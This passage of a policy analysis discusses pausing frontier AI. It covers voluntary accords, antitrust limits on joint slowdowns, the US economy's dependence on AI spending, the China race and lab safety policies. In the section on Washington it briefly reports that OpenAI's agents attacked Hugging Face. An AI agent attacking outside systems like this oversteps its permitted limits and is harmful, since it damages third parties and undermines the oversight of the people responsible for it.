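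The safety accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) calls it "morally binding". A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no fine. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

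Audits could still reduce the danger if they helped labs learn to make AI safer. But in Gan's model, labs race harder when conditions are safer. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, labs raise the share of computing power they use for stronger models from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Racing harder also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain from larger improvements.

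Drivers with better brakes may similarly drive faster. But the model doesn't test how well audits work. Good audits might make a later limit on the speed of AI development easier to enforce, because the auditors would already be inside the labs.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

The law usually bars competitors from agreeing to produce less. The Sherman Act, a US law of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead explains that courts judge them in two ways. They weigh the benefits to competition of most agreements against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output without this weighing, and lawyers call such agreements illegal per se.

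A joint pause could count as a restriction of output, because customers would wait longer for better models. Felstead applies the law to four arrangements that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for pausing work when a model fails a safety test.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
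| Each lab hires the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though an independent auditor makes the rule of reason more likely |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

Competition law therefore can't explain why a lab refuses to slow down alone. It also doesn't stop labs from jointly asking Congress for a law, since American courts protect companies' right to lobby together. It mainly hinders the private agreements labs might make to slow down until Congress acts.

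By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had been sued for allegedly coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The companies' public support for a slowdown is not enough to prove that they agreed to one. The subscribers would also struggle to show what they lost, because the labs kept releasing models. But plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses, and executives who knowingly join a per se illegal agreement can go to prison.

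Safety motives may not protect AI labs in court if they agree to slow down together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court said that competitors could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Labs would have to make a very similar argument to defend a slowdown.

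Labs have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", which implies that the labs want protection from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

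Many competition lawyers would prefer something narrower than a formal antitrust exemption. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. For example, a lab could ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

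Guidance would protect labs less than an exemption would, because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but can't make that promise for customers or state governments. Labs might accept the risk of those lawsuits for shared safety tests, which resemble the technical standards that other industries write together. They would probably want firmer protection before agreeing to delay their products.

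### How much of the economy depends on AI

A government that slowed AI could also slow the economy. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it was about 4% of the economy. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at a yearly rate of 0.1%.

That figure overstates the effect of AI. It includes equipment and software unrelated to AI, and it doesn't subtract imports, which matter because many of the chips come from Taiwan. Furman also pointed out that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without the AI boom, so other industries would have grown faster. He guessed that their faster growth could have made up about half of the difference. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis counted only investment related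 to AI and estimated that it accounted for roughly 40% of growth in the first nine months of 2025, also before subtracting imports.

The sums were larger in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, an increase equal to about 1.2% of quarterly US output. If half of the increase went on imports or data centres abroad (a made-up share, for illustration), the other half added about 0.6% to US output.

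Growth depends on how much spending rises, so even flat spending at a record level would remove that 0.6%. If the five hyperscalers instead cut their yearly capex of roughly $820 billion by a quarter, US output would fall by about another 0.3% on the same assumption. That could turn weak growth into almost none, but it wouldn't cause a deep recession by itself.

Falling share prices could do more damage. At the end of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla made up about a third of the S&P 500. The bank JPMorgan counted 30 companies linked to AI and put them at 44% of the index. Many Americans who have never bought a technology share own part of these companies through their pension funds.

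JPMorgan estimated in 2025 that AI shares had made American households more than $5 trillion richer in a year, and that people were spending about $180 billion more a year as a result, or 3.6 cents for each dollar of new wealth. If a slowdown reduced household wealth by $2 trillion and people cut their spending at the same rate, they would spend about $72 billion less a year, or 0.2% of US output.

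A crash would be far worse. Gita Gopinath, the former second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a fall as large as the dot-com crash of 2000 would cost American households over $20 trillion and reduce economic growth by about two percentage points. If households cut spending by 3.6 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $720 billion, also about 2% of output.

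Such a fall would be far larger than the S&P 500's 0.5% drop on the Monday after Amodei's first essay. A 60-to-90-day wait is therefore unlikely to cause a crash unless it convinces investors that much stricter rules will follow, or sets off selling in an already fragile market.

If spending on AI keeps growing, waiting will also increase the economic harm, because a slowdown in 2028 will threaten more jobs and savings than one in 2027 would have. But a politician who acts early gets blamed for any fall in the market and gets little credit for preventing a disaster that voters never see.

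### The fear of losing to China

American officials also worry that Chinese labs would overtake American ones during a slowdown. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants the US to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. He praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help in a crisis, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

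The time the US can spare depends on the size of its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would need about a year to catch up, because it would have to make discoveries it might otherwise have copied.

Lifland and colleagues think an American slowdown would also slow Chinese labs, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train their own systems on and fewer new methods to steal. This argument is strongest if Chinese labs depend heavily on American work, and it weakens as they catch up and have less to learn.

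Gan asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a government could limit the danger without using up a one-year lead. In the paper's main example, AI development takes 18 months at full speed, so it must finish within 30 months under the rules. Without progress in safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. A lab that devotes all its computing power to safety can halve the danger in about three months, so a 57-fold reduction, which requires nearly six halvings, would take about 17 months.

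That leaves only 13 months for development, which needs 18, unless the lab does safety research at the same time. Computing power doubles every six months in the example, so a lab that starts a year late can develop AI at the original pace with one-eighth of its computers instead of half, and use most of the others for safety research. Both promises can therefore hold if safety research is about as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive as that, no rule can satisfy both.

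How much customers lose also depends on that productivity. At the assumed productivity, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss begins with seven and a half months of safety research, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years. At the lowest productivity at which such a plan still works, they lose 13% and receive nothing for the first two years. Gan does not consider how a lab would pay its computing bills in that time. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government would have to choose its limits before it knew how much customers would lose.

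### What Washington and the voters want

On 14 September, Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was cautious about new rules, and House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House. Many Democrats wanted stronger action, and some prominent Republicans broke with the president. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, opened an investigation into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

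Congress has rarely passed laws to restrain technology companies. In 2024 a group of senators from both parties recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and making it safe, but little followed. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If such a bill passed without strong federal rules, labs could face fewer limits than before.

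Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The Hugging Face attack evidently wasn't enough to prompt action.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, however, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. People often support safety in surveys when the question doesn't mention a financial loss, so their answers might change if a slowdown reduced the value of their pensions.

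The ballot measures to slow data-centre construction, most of which passed in November, were a stronger test. But a voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise or effect on electricity bills without worrying about AI escaping human control. The measures also don't stop a lab from training stronger models in existing data centres.

Soon after the elections, Congress was considering ways to speed up construction. *When Speed Becomes a Weapon* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Senate passed a bill to change how the federal government approves data centres, power lines and other projects, and that the House took it up in early December. The Senate vote was 62 to 33, with fifteen members of the Democratic caucus in favour. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but this does not guarantee a slowdown. Trump can veto bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house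 to override him.

### Would regulation protect the public or the big labs?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to control. Sacks argues that large labs can easily afford the fixed costs of complying, but the many businesses that make small, specialised models cannot.

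If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current annual sales, but half the sales of a start-up that sells $100 million a year.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by exempting small developers. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies that train extremely large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that covered every model. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those people can download and change, so an exemption would leave some of the danger in place.

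Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic, but his main complaint is that they give the industry too much control over its own rules. He doubts that evaluators can remain independent if a lab lets them in voluntarily. They would depend on the companies they judge if the industry paid them well, or want jobs there if it paid them badly. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Karpf compares evaluators without such backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron.

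Amodei's November essay answers part of this criticism, since he now wants the law to require evaluators at every lab. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He responds to the broader charge by arguing that good practices spread without force. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This could work for practices that engineers admire and that cost little, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to delay a profitable model by three months.

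A rule can help both the public and the companies that ask for it, as the cigarette advertising ban may have done. So Anthropic's plan isn't necessarily bad just because the company would probably benefit, but that benefit is a reason to examine details such as who chooses and pays the evaluators. Lawmakers could also adopt the parts that Anthropic would find costly, such as the power to block training, and reject an exemption from competition law.

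### What the labs have done since September

After their leaders called for slower progress, the labs kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and GPT-6.2 later. Altman and Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models, so they did not break their word. But because of the releases, customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

Besides adopting the 14-day wait, Anthropic pushed back some releases and delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. These steps are better evidence of concern than an essay, although companies also delay models for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of chips. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' strongest unreleased models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

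The labs have called for restraint, but spending plans have risen, and Amazon and Google still intend to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. The calls have not visibly changed what the labs' suppliers are building.

The labs' safety policies also let them keep up with less careful rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training any model it could not make safe enough. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that such a promise made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If it thought a rival was ahead, it could continue despite that risk.

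OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards to match a less careful rival, but the company has promised to check first that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to admit the change publicly. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its safeguards would protect society only if other companies adopted similar ones.

Each of these policies makes sense for one company, because a careful lab achieves less if a careless one releases something just as dangerous. But if several labs follow such policies, each has a reason to relax its safeguards when another does. A clause in OpenAI's founding charter would have the opposite effect. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. Felstead points out that OpenAI has never defined exactly when this promise would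 apply, and that keeping it might break competition law.
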